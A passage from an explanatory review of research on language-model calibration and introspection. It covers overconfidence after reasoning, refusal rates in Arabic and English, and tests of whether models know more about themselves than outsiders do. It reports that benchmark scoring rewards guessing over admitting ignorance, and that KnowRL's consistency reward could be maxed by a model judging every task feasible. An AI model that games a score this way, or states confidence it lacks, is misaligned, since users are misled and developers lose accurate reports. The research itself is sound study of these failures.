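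That may partly be a misunderstanding. A request for all the possible answers can reasonably mean every answer that isn't absurd, and a user might want them. By one measure, the reasoned summaries included the true answer on 74.1% of questions, compared with 71.3% for single answers. The experiment therefore shows that the usual prompts don't elicit an accurate description of a model's own answers, though a different prompt, or training for the purpose, might.

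### Confidence after reasoning

Reasoning can also make a model more overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 on five question sets, including SimpleQA. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. When allowed to reason more, they became more confident, especially on questions they got wrong.

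This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence than ordinary ones. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart and still be overconfident, and extra reasoning can improve calibration up to a point and then worsen it. A longer chain of reasoning gives the model more text in support of its answer, whether or not that text is true.

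Mei and colleagues also had the models look for flaws in their earlier reasoning. In one example, a model dated a commission from the artist Jasper Johns to the sculptor Richard Serra to 1961, with 75% confidence, when the right year was 1969. In its review, the model described the reasoning as relying on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%. Such reviews improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse. Even where the reviews helped, they used written reasoning that any other model could have read, so the improvement doesn't require access to anything private.

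### Declining in Arabic and in English

The plainest way for a model to report ignorance is to decline to answer. Among the facts they had labelled unknown, Aijaz and colleagues counted those for which the model declined in at least one of the eight samples.

| Model | Declined, Arabic | Declined, English | AUROC of internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% | 0.953 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% | 0.923 |
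| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% | Not tested |

Llama declined to answer about ten times as often in Arabic as in English, but the share of facts it didn't know was at most 1.4 times as high. That share was 93% in Arabic and, for every model, at least 67% in English. Llama's rate of declining must therefore depend heavily on something other than what it knows, such as how its developers trained it to respond in each language.

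The classifier separated known facts from unknown ones better with Llama's activations than with those of either Gemma model, yet Llama almost never declined to answer in English. Gemma-4-12B's activations also carried a strong signal, but it declined on only one in a thousand unknown English facts. Researchers can therefore easily detect a signal that has very little effect on whether the model declines to answer.

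The labels can't show how often a model declines questions it could have answered, because a fact that the model could recall but always declined to state would be labelled unknown. A refusal is therefore hard to interpret. An answer given without hesitation is almost no evidence that the model knows the fact, since these models answered that way for most of the facts they didn't know.

### Why guessing pays

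Kalai and colleagues suggest why a model might have a signal but not report it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p$ points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing is better however small $p$ is.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40. The second guesses and gets four of them right, so it scores 64 to the first model's 60, but it also makes 36 false statements. Developers who choose the model with the higher score, or train for that score, will favour the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for declining, and the tenth gives partial credit at best.

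They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. TruthRL's reward corresponds to a threshold of 50%, at which a model with a 55% chance of being right about the lighthouse should answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, answering loses 0.80 on average, and it should decline. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

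The argument shows what a model should do to score well, but not how much of models' actual behaviour comes from such scoring. It explains guessing better than overconfidence. A test that rewards only correct answers gives a model a reason to answer 1987, but no reason to claim 90% confidence in that answer when asked for a percentage. The argument also doesn't explain why Llama declines to answer much more often in Arabic, where guessing would raise its score just as much.

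Rewarding a model for consistent claims about itself is not enough to fix this. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had a model invent tasks and judge eight times whether it could do each one. The reward was the share of judgements that agreed. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test of how consistently it judged its own tasks rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, and it became better at recognising unanswerable questions. But the reward does not depend on whether the model can do the task, so a model that judged every task feasible would get the maximum reward.

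### Does the model know more than an outsider?

Researchers test for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character of a response they would give. They also trained a different model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. When the researchers later altered a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match.

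A sceptic in the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong post about the paper, suggested a simpler explanation. A model asked for the third letter of the answer it would give might just work out the answer and report its third letter. The model would predict itself accurately without needing to know anything about its own uncertainty. On the lighthouse question, it could predict "1987" this way without knowing that it answers differently in almost half of its samples.

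Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. A model may predict itself better than a second model does merely because the two models are different, and any close relative would have done as well. They therefore compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that started their training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference directly, from the probabilities of the sentences:

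$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\ln P(S_1)-\ln P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should have matched them better than they matched the probabilities of a near-identical model. They did not, and a similar experiment on predicting the next word had the same result. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they understood the task. But they had not been specially trained to predict their own outputs, and the result for grammar may not hold for facts about lighthouses.

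The researchers who designed the Delegate Game also devised a test closer to ordinary questions. In their Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without seeing that answer, and must choose a different one. To succeed reliably, it must work out what it would have answered. For comparison, the researchers told the model that its answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. Four models for which the researchers had probabilities chose their second most likely option in 44% to 73% of their changes. That is consistent with models predicting their own earlier answers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 also became less certain in general, so they may simply have chosen more randomly. The researchers suspect that all but one of the models used some such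 substitute for self-prediction.

Models seem to have even less insight into their broader behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions of how they would act, for example whether they would give way under pressure, had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. This rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, in every model family tested, a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that gave the same answers. It may be easier for a model to explain an answer it has just given than to predict how it will act, and neither task involves estimating how often a recalled fact would be right.

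*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers on a broad multiple-choice test were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, so the predicting model's strength mattered more than whether it was judging its own answers.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) show how such a comparison can hide a real difference. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activations had little or no advantage. But the three models they tested were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a classifier that detected whether one model would answer correctly could usually predict another's result too.

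The researchers therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than the other model's activations did in all nine comparisons, with a gap of about 5%, but they had no advantage on mathematics. This fits the idea that the part of the signal found only in a model's own activations comes from memory, because two models can find the same calculation hard for the same reasons but have learned different facts. The choice of questions may exaggerate the gap, since any sign that the other model will succeed is misleading on these questions.

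This is the most direct evidence that a model contains information about its own factual knowledge that an outsider lacks. It also bears on Aijaz and colleagues' high scores. Most facts unknown to one of their models were unknown to the others, so a classifier reading a different model's activations might have done nearly as well. But Ashuach and colleagues, too, extracted the information with classifiers trained on labelled answers, and they did not test whether the models use it when deciding how to reply.
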